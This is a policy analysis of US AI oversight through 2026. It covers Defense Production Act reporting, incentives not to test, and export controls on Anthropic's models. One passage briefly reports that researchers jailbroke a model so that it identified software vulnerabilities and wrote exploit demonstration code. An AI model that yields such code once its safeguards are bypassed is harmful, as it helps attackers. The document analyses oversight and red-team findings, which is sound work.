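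Passing the duties in two stages also requires a willing legislature. A president acting without Congress can use only the powers that existing statutes provide. If a statute allows the government to collect information but not to order tests, the president can ask for whatever test results companies already have, or only for facts about compute.

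## Whether a duty to report results becomes a duty to test

A company that only has to report existing results can answer that it has none. If most companies would rather run a test than tell the government that, the duty works much like a duty to test. But the duty also gives companies a reason not to test, because they would have to report any bad results.

### What the text required

In its draft rule in the Federal Register, BIS asked companies for a model's results in "relevant AI red-team testing". The rule set no pass mark and did not explicitly require companies to run tests. In the introduction, BIS said it wanted results from tests "that the company has conducted". The deadlines also suggest that BIS wanted existing results. A company had 14 days to complete an unfinished answer, while the EU's Code of Practice recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model.

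The drafting left some room for argument because BIS omitted the words "has conducted" from the regulation itself and did not define "relevant" or "incomplete". A determined official could have called a filing incomplete because it contained no results for a finished model. The company could have replied that it had answered truthfully and that nothing in the rule required it to produce new information, and it would have had the stronger argument.

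The executive order did not require tests either. It directed NIST to write guidelines "to enable developers" to carry out red-teaming (Federal Register, 2023). The drafters were explicit when they wanted guidance to become binding. Section 4.3 told the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate NIST's voluntary AI risk framework into guidelines for critical infrastructure, and then told agencies to take steps to mandate all or part of those guidelines. Section 4.2 contains no such instruction for model developers.

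The law firm Covington nevertheless told clients in its summary that the order "requires red-teaming", although its detailed account of the same section lists only information that companies must provide. The news site CIO Dive later described the order more accurately, as requiring companies to submit safety tests to the government. A misreading like Covington's can affect what companies do. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of a New York City law on hiring software, cites earlier research showing that cautious firms sometimes follow rules that may not apply to them, especially when a new law's scope is unclear.

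### Follow-up questions about a blank

Suppose a company that trains large models all year tells BIS in spring that it has run no tests on biological weapons. BIS can ask it to clarify its answer within seven days, for example by confirming that no contractor ran such a test either. After the July notice, BIS can ask why the company has not tested, and after the October notice, when it plans to. The draft's open-ended list of topics would have allowed both questions.

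The company could keep replying that it had decided not to test, and no clause would have penalised it. But each reply would take up lawyers' and managers' time, and after a year BIS would hold four statements that the company had chosen not to test. Many companies would find it easier to run a test. This pressure depends on officials noticing that results are missing and continuing to ask for them, and an understaffed office might file the replies unread.

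### Questions that imply good practice

According to SIIA's comment on the draft, the survey BIS sent out in January 2024 collected scores on a set of general benchmarks and asked about model evaluations. SIIA wanted BIS to ask whether companies had the right safeguards in place "rather than focusing on the concept of a 'pause'" in development or deployment. It also objected that outside evaluators, though valuable for assessing risk, are not usually in a position to judge whether a model is suitable for deployment.

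SIIA did not quote the questions, so they may have been more neutral than its objections suggest. But companies can infer an expectation even from a neutral question. If BIS asks under what conditions a company would pause training, a company with no such conditions has to say so, knowing that officials will compare its answer with its rivals'. SIIA wanted room for longer explanations partly because companies will often need to combine safeguards in the model with those in the application built around it. A company that relied on both could look careless if the form covered only the model.

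Questions about named benchmarks put more direct pressure on companies to test, because a company that hasn't run the benchmark has to leave the answer blank. Most companies would probably run a multiple-choice test, since it takes little effort. A study of how much a model helps people plan a weapon takes recruits, experts and weeks of work, so a company might leave that answer blank. Survey questions are therefore likely to produce more of the easy tests, which are often the least informative. SIIA warned that the benchmarks then in use were imperfect measures that companies might game.

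### Optional guidance as the expected baseline

BIS's draft left out the order's reference to NIST guidance. METR asked BIS to restore it by requesting results "based on relevant guidance from NIST AI 800-1". That document, on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models, was also still a draft. METR reasoned that the order called for connecting the results to NIST guidance and that BIS should encourage developers to provide results informed by it.

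A reporting rule could make NIST's voluntary guidance the normal standard, even though companies could still legally ignore it. If the rule asks for results that follow the guidance, a company with its own methods has to explain the difference every quarter. Officials would get used to reading reports in NIST's terms, and companies would have a reason to adopt those terms even where they thought their own tests were better.

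The same wording could also have let a company report less. If BIS asked only for tests based on NIST's guidance, a company that had ignored the guidance could claim to have no such results. METR's amendment addressed this by adding the order's four subjects, including biological weapons and self-replication, and asking for the results of any tests the company had conducted on them. METR explained that it wanted these results where the developer had run the relevant evaluations. It did not ask BIS to require the tests, although it conducts such tests professionally.

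### A record of known danger

Once a company has reported that its model gives real help with a weapon, neither the company nor the government can later claim ignorance. If someone uses the model in an attack, investigators can ask what each did after the report. BIS planned to keep the reports confidential, which would have limited public pressure, but officials who had read the warning would still have had to consider their own responsibility. The company would have had a strong reason to add safeguards before release, even though the rule did not require any.

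A company comes under this pressure only after a test has produced a bad result. Before then, the prospect of it gives the company a reason not to test, since a company that runs no tests has no warning on file.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which proposes an early-warning system for dangerous AI abilities, describes a similar problem. Testers may keep results from the government because the results could get them into trouble. For example, if a model infers classified nuclear information in response to a tester's prompt, the tester might face criminal penalties for receiving secrets without permission, so reporting the danger would mean admitting to a possible crime. It is unclear how the law applies to AI.

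### The incentive not to look

A simple model shows when reporting leads to more testing and when it leads to less. A developer tests if

b + s ≥ c + q × r

Here b is the benefit of testing to the developer, such as finding a flaw before customers do, and s is the harm to the developer from leaving a blank in the report, which testing avoids. The cost of the test is c, the chance that it produces an alarming result is q, and the harm to the developer from having to report such a result is r. The numbers below are invented and have no particular unit. Unless the table states otherwise, b = 2, c = 1, q = 0.3 and r = 5.

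| Situation | b + s | c + q × r | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report results | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Results reportable, blanks cost nothing | 2 | 2.5 | No |
| Results reportable, a blank costs 1 | 3 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Results reportable, blanks cost nothing, r falls to 3 | 2 | 1.9 | Yes |
| Results reportable, a blank costs 1, q rises to 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | No |

With these numbers, a reporting duty leads the developer to skip a test it would otherwise have run. A government can reverse this by making it harder to leave answers blank, for example by questioning the developer persistently, or by reducing the harm a developer faces for reporting bad results. The legal safe harbour that Kolt and colleagues proposed would do the latter.

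The last row is the most worrying. When the penalty for a blank is 1, the developer tests only if it puts the chance of an alarming result at 40% or less, so a developer that already suspects its model is dangerous is the most likely to avoid finding out. In practice, the benefit of testing may also rise with suspicion, because a company wants to know about a flaw that could ruin it. Suspicion then discourages testing only if the expected loss from reporting rises faster than that benefit.

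Developers can also choose how thoroughly to test. Suppose a superficial test costs 0.3, has a 5% chance of an alarming result and brings a benefit of 0.5. If leaving a blank makes the developer worse off by 1, running this test leaves it better off by 0.5 + 1 − 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.95, where 0.25 is the expected loss from an alarming result. The thorough test in the third row leaves it better off by 0.5, so the developer would choose the superficial one, and officials would receive a reassuring result in place of a blank. Pressure to fill in blanks can therefore make reports less informative unless officials can judge the quality of the tests.

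Polinsky and Shavell (2012) studied a more general version of this problem in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. They modelled firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products cause. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that finds bad news can keep quiet, and customers can't tell whether it is hiding something or never investigated. Mandatory disclosure removes that option, which makes the information worth less to firms, so fewer pay for it. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information firms have but leads them to gather less.

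Their case for voluntary disclosure depends on customers making better choices because firms that investigate more also find and publish more good news. This part of the argument applies only weakly to confidential reports to BIS, which would not have informed customers in either case. The loss of information applies more directly, because a government can't learn from a test that nobody ran.

Polinsky and Shavell also point out that a government could require disclosure without discouraging research if it could perfectly control which risks firms investigate. Real regulators have only partial control. American rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test fire resistance but not the toxicity of the smoke.

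One recent proposal for AI tries to make testing less risky for developers by limiting what becomes public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers agreements under which outside evaluators review a developer's work from within the company. One option lets the developer block publication of the findings but still requires it to disclose the purpose and dates of the review. In the model's terms, this greatly reduces r while leaving some disadvantage to having no review. But if the developer blocks publication, the public learns that a review took place but not what it found.

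### What disclosure rules did in other fields

The closest evidence on a duty to report only what one already knows comes from a study of genetic testing in Australia. Australians who apply for life insurance must disclose genetic results they have received, but nobody has to take a test. Keogh, van Vliet and colleagues (2009), in *Is uptake of genetic testing for colorectal cancer influenced by knowledge of insurance implications?*, offered genetic results through a free clinic to members of families with a mutation that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer. Until August 2003 the researchers did not mention insurance, and 9 of 47 people (19%) did not obtain their results. After that they explained the duty to tell insurers, and 29 of 59 (49%) did not obtain theirs.

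The study was small and did not assign people to the two groups at random. The second group included fewer people who had already had bowel cancer, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The new procedure also gave people an extra chance to opt out at the start, which 11 took. Of the other 48, 18 (38%) still went without their results, about twice the earlier rate. People deciding about their own health differ from companies deciding about a product, but they faced the incentive in the table's second row. A bad result could do them serious harm, while not knowing had no consequences with the insurer.

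Disclosure had a much better effect on American drinking water. From 1998, local water utilities had to give customers yearly reports listing any violations of water standards. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, used national records from 1990 to 2001. They compared how violations changed at similar utilities on either side of the size limits that determined how a utility had to publish its report. Disclosure reduced violations of health standards by about 33%, and the effect lasted at least four years.

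The effect did not depend on customers' income or politics, so Baker and colleagues think the utilities most likely learned from measuring and reporting their own performance. They could not rule out that some utilities timed their samples to avoid finding violations, a practice observed in earlier research. An AI developer might similarly learn from having to organize its results. But the utilities already had to test their water and meet limits on contaminants, and a missed reading was itself a violation. The study shows what disclosure can add when testing is already required, and BIS's draft did not require testing.

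Even a duty to test can be avoided if the rules allow gaps in testing. American states run the air monitors that show whether their counties meet federal pollution limits, and a monitor may usually miss up to 25% of its required readings each quarter. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether monitors went offline when local governments expected dirty air. One monitor's sampling rate fell by 33% on days when Jersey City issued pollution alerts. Across 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, the researchers found clusters of monitors with similar patterns in at least 14 metropolitan areas.

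Monitors in counties that already violated the federal limits were 64% more likely to show the pattern than others in the same state. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency suggested that local staff might have been doing maintenance before the pollution arrived. Mu and colleagues doubted this, because the supposed maintenance made the monitors miss the peaks. The counties with the most to lose from a bad reading missed more of them, which fits the model well but does not prove intent. The researchers suggest filling the gaps with estimates from nearby monitors, so that a missing reading no longer helps the county.

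New York City's law on hiring software comes closest to AI testing. According to DLA Piper (2026), employers must have an independent auditor check the software for racial and gender bias every year, and they must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law sets no pass mark. *Null Compliance* reports that 155 student investigators searched for published audits from 391 employers and found only 18. In a later search that was not limited to those employers, Gerchick and co-authors (2025) found 44 audit reports by November 2024.

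Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so the missing audits do not prove that they broke it. But the published audits were favourable. They compared how often the software selected people from different groups, and only 9 of 386 ratios fell below 0.8, the level at which American officials traditionally begin to suspect discrimination. Auditors told researchers that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for audits and then withheld them. Publishing a bad ratio could help someone sue the employer, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the fine for publishing nothing.

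The city's law did not mention the 0.8 level, yet employers had good reason to treat it as a pass mark, which supports the idea that optional guidance can become a baseline. The low number of audits shows that a baseline may affect what companies publish more than it affects what they fix.

### When reporting amounts to a safety regime

A compute notice would help with one weakness of the New York law, which is that researchers could not tell whether an employer was missing an audit or had nothing to audit. Officials who know which companies have trained models above a compute threshold can see whose test results are missing, and have a reason to ask about them.

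A reporting duty would work as a safety regime only if officials pressed companies about blanks in their reports until testing became the easier choice. Officials would also need agreed testing methods, so that a superficial test did not satisfy them. BIS's draft gave them wide freedom to ask questions but no agreed methods. If BIS had adopted METR's amendment, listed specific tests and followed up persistently, the rule could have made most developers test, even though it required only reports.

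The difference would have been smaller for the leading companies. They had promised in July 2023 to red-team their major models, so most were going to test anyway, and the reporting duty mainly affected which tests they ran and how thoroughly. It would have mattered more for a newcomer that had made no such promise.

California's SB 53 goes somewhat further than BIS did. As *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out, the law does not directly require outside evaluations. But a large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, so it must run any test it promises there. The developer still chooses how much to promise, and outsiders may find it hard to verify what it reports. The EU instead requires evaluations directly.

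An explicit duty to test prevents companies from choosing not to look for problems, provided officials can check that the tests are serious. BIS's draft had no such duty, so the best way to get more testing would have been to ask companies about every answer they left blank and make it safe for them to report bad results. But repeated questions about weapons tests would have been harder to present as an ordinary survey of the defence industry.

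## Whether a defence survey power can reach safety test results

When President Biden signed his order in October 2023, no federal law told AI developers to report their test results. The order relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, an information-gathering power in a law meant to keep the military supplied. BIS could therefore demand red-team results only if they counted as information for administering that Act.

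### What section 705 allows

The Act has three working parts. Title I lets the president require a company to put defence contracts ahead of other orders and, more controversially, to accept those contracts. Title III offers loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and general powers, including section 705. Under that section, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president may obtain information from "any person as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act.

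Information collected under the survey power has to help with something else the Act allows, such as choosing which factories to subsidise, or with studies of what American industry can supply. But the words "or appropriate, in his discretion" largely let the president decide what helps.

The maximum fine for refusing to answer is $10,000. A year of AI reports would probably cost a company far more in staff time, so the fine alone would not persuade it to answer. Bullock notes that a company could also face criminal penalties, which its directors would take more seriously. The same maximum fine applies to anyone who unlawfully discloses what companies submit. It is a weak deterrent to a deliberate leak, since a rival might pay far more for another developer's test results.

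Presidents have mostly used section 705 for industrial base assessments. Officials choose an industry, survey its companies and write a long report on whether it can meet defence needs, and then the work ends. BIS assessed the artificial intelligence industry this way in 1994. Even ordinary surveys have had critics, including President George H. W. Bush, who said after signing a renewal of the Act in 1992 that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses.

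### From chip counts to weapons tests

Suppose the Defense Department urgently needs computing power to adapt a model for military intelligence. It would learn from a compute notice that one company has 30,000 H100 chips, where they are, and that a training run will occupy them from June to early September. The president could then use Title I to give the military's work priority, or Title III to help pay for another data centre. Each fact in the notice is relevant to a decision under the Act, much as a count of machine tools would be in a survey of aircraft makers.

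Reliability tests fit the survey power almost as well. BIS expected suppliers to build AI models into military equipment, so it had good reason to ask how developers test them.

Results on biological weapons need a longer argument, which rests partly on the Act's definition of "national defense". Besides military production, the definition covers homeland security, energy production, space, emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure protection. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the first Trump administration and the Biden administration used the Act to give vaccine contracts priority and fund makers of medical supplies. If a red team found that a model made it much easier to produce a pathogen, a president might want to use the same powers to expand vaccine production in advance. This is a better justification than BIS's general point that the defence industry must prepare for enemies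 who use AI, because it connects the test result to particular powers in the Act.

The same argument does not justify everything BIS could have asked. The draft rule's open-ended fourth topic would have let officials ask how a company decides that a model is ready for release, which has little to do with vaccine factories or military contracts. Requests for the results of bias tests would also have been hard to justify. A power to obtain information does not obviously include a power to make a company create it, so section 705 would have been a poor basis for ordering new tests.

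### Oversight without a vote in Congress

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, asked BIS to withdraw the rule. It called relying on the Act "an inappropriate use of emergency powers" and denied that AI was an emergency. It also objected that the reporting would be "ongoing and indefinite" and would extend government oversight into areas where officials lacked clear authority. In its formal comment, which Bullock summarises, the group argued that presidents should not use the Act outside emergencies for purposes not directly related to defence production. The Mercatus Center had made a similar complaint about the Act's text and history.

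Critics on the free-market right still hold this view of the Act in general. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the Act as a wartime law that presidents of both parties have turned into a general tool of economic intervention, under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". But Congress did much of that expanding itself when it added emergency preparedness, and later critical infrastructure, to the definition.

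The critics' main objection was that Congress had never voted to let officials supervise a whole industry, which they thought the AI reports would allow. A survey of steel makers, by contrast, helps the government buy steel. BIS's own explanation gave the critics some support, because the bureau wanted the government to have current information "when making policy decisions" about AI and national defence. That is a much looser purpose than writing a single assessment.

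### Bullock's reply

Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, thought the critics' policy objection was reasonable but their legal objection was weak. The Act does not require a survey under section 705 to end, and the Act as a whole is not limited to increasing defence production. Presidents have used its other powers to supply California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis and to stop Chinese companies from buying stakes in American chip makers. Bullock also cites James Baker, a former federal judge, who predicted in 2021 that using section 705 on AI companies would cause controversy but thought "the authority it presents is strong".

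The Act can be used outside emergencies, despite claims that it cannot. H.R. 7688, a House bill to rewrite the Act, would allow Title I orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Its sponsors would not need to add that condition if the Act already contained it, and they did not propose it for section 705.

The complaint about indefinite reporting is stronger, because past surveys ended. But section 705 sets no time limit, and a single survey of such a fast-moving industry would soon be out of date.

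A court might still have read the Act narrowly. Under the major questions doctrine, judges are sceptical when an agency claims vast authority from ambiguous text. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, notes that the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The AI reports were tiny by comparison, since BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year for all companies together would cost $1 million at $200 an hour. The doctrine would have posed a more serious threat if BIS had used repeated questions to push companies into testing, because it would then have been claiming some control over how they developed their models.

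Bullock was probably right about the core of the rule. A request for existing results on weapons and cyberattacks fits both the broad wording of section 705 and the wide definition of national defence. His argument is weaker on the fourth topic, where BIS had not said what it would ask or which power under the Act the answers would serve.

### Why nobody went to court

No court appears to have ruled on the question. BIS never finalized its draft, and Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Bullock expected that any lawsuit would have to come from one of the companies required to report, and the leading developers had accepted mandatory reporting in principle.

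He reports that Anthropic also asked BIS to adjust some definitions and protect the answers properly. OpenAI came closer to a legal objection by asking BIS to use the information only for the purpose stated in the order. Section 705 contains no such restriction, and Bullock acknowledged that BIS could change its questions and how it used the answers as AI developed.

These companies had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, so they had little to gain from a lawsuit. Their acceptance is good evidence that they found the reports tolerable, but weak evidence that the government could lawfully require them, because a company may comply with a legally doubtful demand if it agrees with the aim or needs the government's goodwill.

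### The threat against Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic did not want the military to use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act unless the company agreed to the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote before the deadline, thought Hegseth probably had Title I in mind. Title I's best-established use is to give the government priority for a product a company already sells. A demand for Claude without Anthropic's usage restrictions would be easier to contest. The government could call it the same product on new terms, while Anthropic could say it sells no such product to anyone. An order to retrain Claude without its safety training would look even more like a demand for a new product, which the Act does not clearly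 authorise. Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining violated its freedom of speech.

Rozenshtein thinks Biden's use of the Act "cuts both ways" for Anthropic. That use made it harder for the company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But even if the Act covers AI, each demand still needs its own legal basis, and a power to ask questions is very different from a power to compel work.

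The precedent probably helped the government only a little, since no court had endorsed it and section 705 is worded differently from Title I. BIS's reasoning may have been more useful to Hegseth than the reports themselves. BIS had written that makers of military equipment would need these models, and an official demanding a model under the Act has to make a similar case.

Hegseth's threat also showed a risk in the legal argument for the reports. Section 705 lets the president collect information that helps to administer the Act, which includes Title I. A stronger case that the reports fit the statute therefore makes it easier for a later administration to justify using them to decide which company's model to demand. Rozenshtein notes that Republicans had called Biden's reporting requirement overreach, yet a Republican administration was now threatening something far more coercive.

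### The Act's short renewals

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. Its *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension from January to 30 September 2026. Congress then moved the date to 11 December 2026 in a stopgap funding law, which was signed on 2 September according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). The clause, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), changes only the expiry date.

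A longer renewal is in doubt. Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reported in July that the House had voted to extend the Act through 2031 as part of the annual defence bill. If Congress does not act again, most of the Act, including section 705, will expire on 11 December.

H.R. 7688 would also extend the Act to 2031, but it would change what a president can collect. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. By mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill. The text published by the U.S. Congress includes these changes:

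| Subject | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| What the president may collect | Information "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" | Information that is "necessary" |
| Industry studies | Information collected in order to carry them out | Information essential to carrying them out |
| Maximum fine for refusing to answer, or for unlawful disclosure | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Sensitive personal information | No specific ban | The president may not use section 705 to obtain it |
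| Definition of national defence | Includes emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure | Adds preparing for and responding to public health emergencies |
| Lawsuits against actions under the Act | No requirement to use one particular court | Only in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia |

The first two changes would help a company that wanted to challenge a vague question. BIS would have to show that it needed the answer, and the president's judgement would carry less weight. Questions about compute would probably meet this standard, since officials cannot assess an industry's capacity without the answers, but questions about release decisions probably would not. The ban on sensitive personal information could also rule out some questions that supporters of fuller reports had suggested, such as those about staff vetting.

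However, if the wider definition counts preparing for a public health emergency as national defence in its own right, a test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen for a biological weapon is easier to connect to the Act. The bill could therefore strengthen the case for asking about the most dangerous test results while weakening the case for open-ended questions.

### Whether a lawful survey would be wise

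Even if a court had upheld the reports, section 705 might have been the wrong basis for them. Its great advantage was speed. BIS sent out its first survey within 90 days of the order, while the federal bills described earlier have not yet become law. Bullock also thought that officials would learn from the work which questions to ask and how to interpret the answers, and that any stricter law would depend on that experience.

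But a programme built on section 705 is fragile. Trump ended this one by executive order. If it had survived, companies could have questioned whether they had to send the notices due in October 2025, because the Act had lapsed at the time. The discretion that let Biden ask about biological weapons would also let a later president ask different questions for other reasons.

A president who cannot get a law through Congress could reduce these risks by asking for less information. Requests for compute facts and existing test results on weapons and cyberattacks are the easiest to defend, and BIS could list its questions in the regulation so that companies and judges knew the limits. A law could also restrict what officials do with the answers, and it could require tests, which section 705 does not clearly allow. Bullock believed the BIS rule was lawful, but he wrote that in an ideal world Congress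 would explicitly authorise such a system.

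## Whether information sharing turns into control over releases

The survey power BIS used in 2024 let it ask what a model could do, but not decide who could use it. Critics of reporting fear that officials who learn of a dangerous ability will go on to restrict the model. The best test of this fear so far came in June 2026, when the US government restricted new models from Anthropic and then from OpenAI, although no law required a licence to release an AI model.

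### The June order and its disclaimer

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities rather than a compute threshold.

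Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model it was building met the definition. The developer could also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. S&P Global (2026) describes this access as coming before public release, but trusted partners usually get a model before the public. Officials could therefore run their own tests early and help decide who used the model next.

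Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Two later clauses limit the value of that assurance. Section 5(a) leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched, and section 5(c) gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, said the disclaimer ruled out an AI version of the agency that approves medicines, but that the benchmark was what a workable mandatory scheme would need. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the disclaimer gave up little, because the administration could not lawfully have required licences without authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The order named no such statute, but the Commerce Department relied on one ten days later.

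### The export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend against cyberattacks. In the weeks before the launch, the US government and the UK AI Security Institute helped red-team Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, wrote that the government had reviewed and cleared the model. Anthropic mentioned only the testing, but officials apparently let the launch go ahead.

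At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had seen a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had used a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The finding that led to the controls came from another company's tests rather than from a report Anthropic was required to make.

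The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the government's position as described by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. By his account, the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to stop attackers, who could have used another model.

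Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But the government's motives are also in doubt, because it was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Defense Secretary Hegseth welcomed the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. An article in Transformer, *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, suggested that officials were more eager to punish Anthropic than alarmed by the model. To the extent that the feud explains the controls, the case is weaker evidence of how officials normally react to a worrying test result.

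Commerce first relaxed the controls on 26 June, when it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex to a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

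*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions to the decision. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments.

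In this case, control over releases came first and the added reporting followed. Anthropic also promised officials expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. Not all of this was new, because Anthropic had been testing models with the government for nearly two years, but losing its two best products gave it strong reasons to offer more.

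### Whether using a model is an export

The letter was an "is-informed" letter. A 2018 export control law lets Commerce use such letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular activity, as Just Security explains. Commerce had often used them to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Rozenshtein writes that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. In a letter to Commerce on 18 June (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress also called it a significant new use of the power.

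The export rules are hard to apply to someone who queries a model, because that person sees only its answers and not its weights or source code. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released", and BIS has previously said that potential access alone is not enough. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service that the rules don't cover. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore considers the government's position a considerable stretch. It also points out that the letter applied to all foreign nationals, although the rule it cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China.

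Commerce could respond that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers and training their own model on them. It could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that an answer is itself controlled technology if it contains information needed to build cyberattack tools. He finds the government's authority plausible, but notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law clearly covered it already.

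On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the letter. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case is closer to what critics of reporting fear, because the company itself had shown officials what its model could do. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for a month. Officials then asked for a limited release. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model to a small group of partners instead of the general public.

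In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the model did not reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety framework. The model had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI still supported a phased release, because tests cannot cover every way people might use a model. But it objected to the government's role, writing that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

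Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the release. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part. Axios reported that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to about 20 partners. Semafor also described the partners as government-approved.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed CAISSI, then tested the model further. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

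There is no sign that the government ordered OpenAI to do any of this. But Anthropic's models had been offline for almost two weeks when officials made their request. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI had been working with the administration since before the controls on Anthropic, so fear of similar treatment doesn't explain why the company began sharing information. It may help explain why the company accepted the limits.

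### The administration's account

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who leads BIS, defended the controls before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global, he said they were based on the government's own risk assessment, carried out by CAISI. He said that is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications. A Commerce spokesman had earlier told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked to protect American security while keeping the country's lead in AI.

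Kessler cited the June order as the current framework for releases. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward "voluntarily". Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

The order does not penalize developers that stay out of the framework, but the head of the bureau that administers export controls told Congress that the bureau could use other powers against them. That statement weakens the claim that the framework is voluntary more than anything its critics have written.

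### The secret framework

The White House said it had finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would begin to use the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). A coalition of groups from the left and right called for its publication in September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that mainly large companies had read the framework and that officials had largely left out open-source developers.

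The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. The government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Around the end of October, the White House declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders still could not tell which findings would lead officials to ask for a delay.

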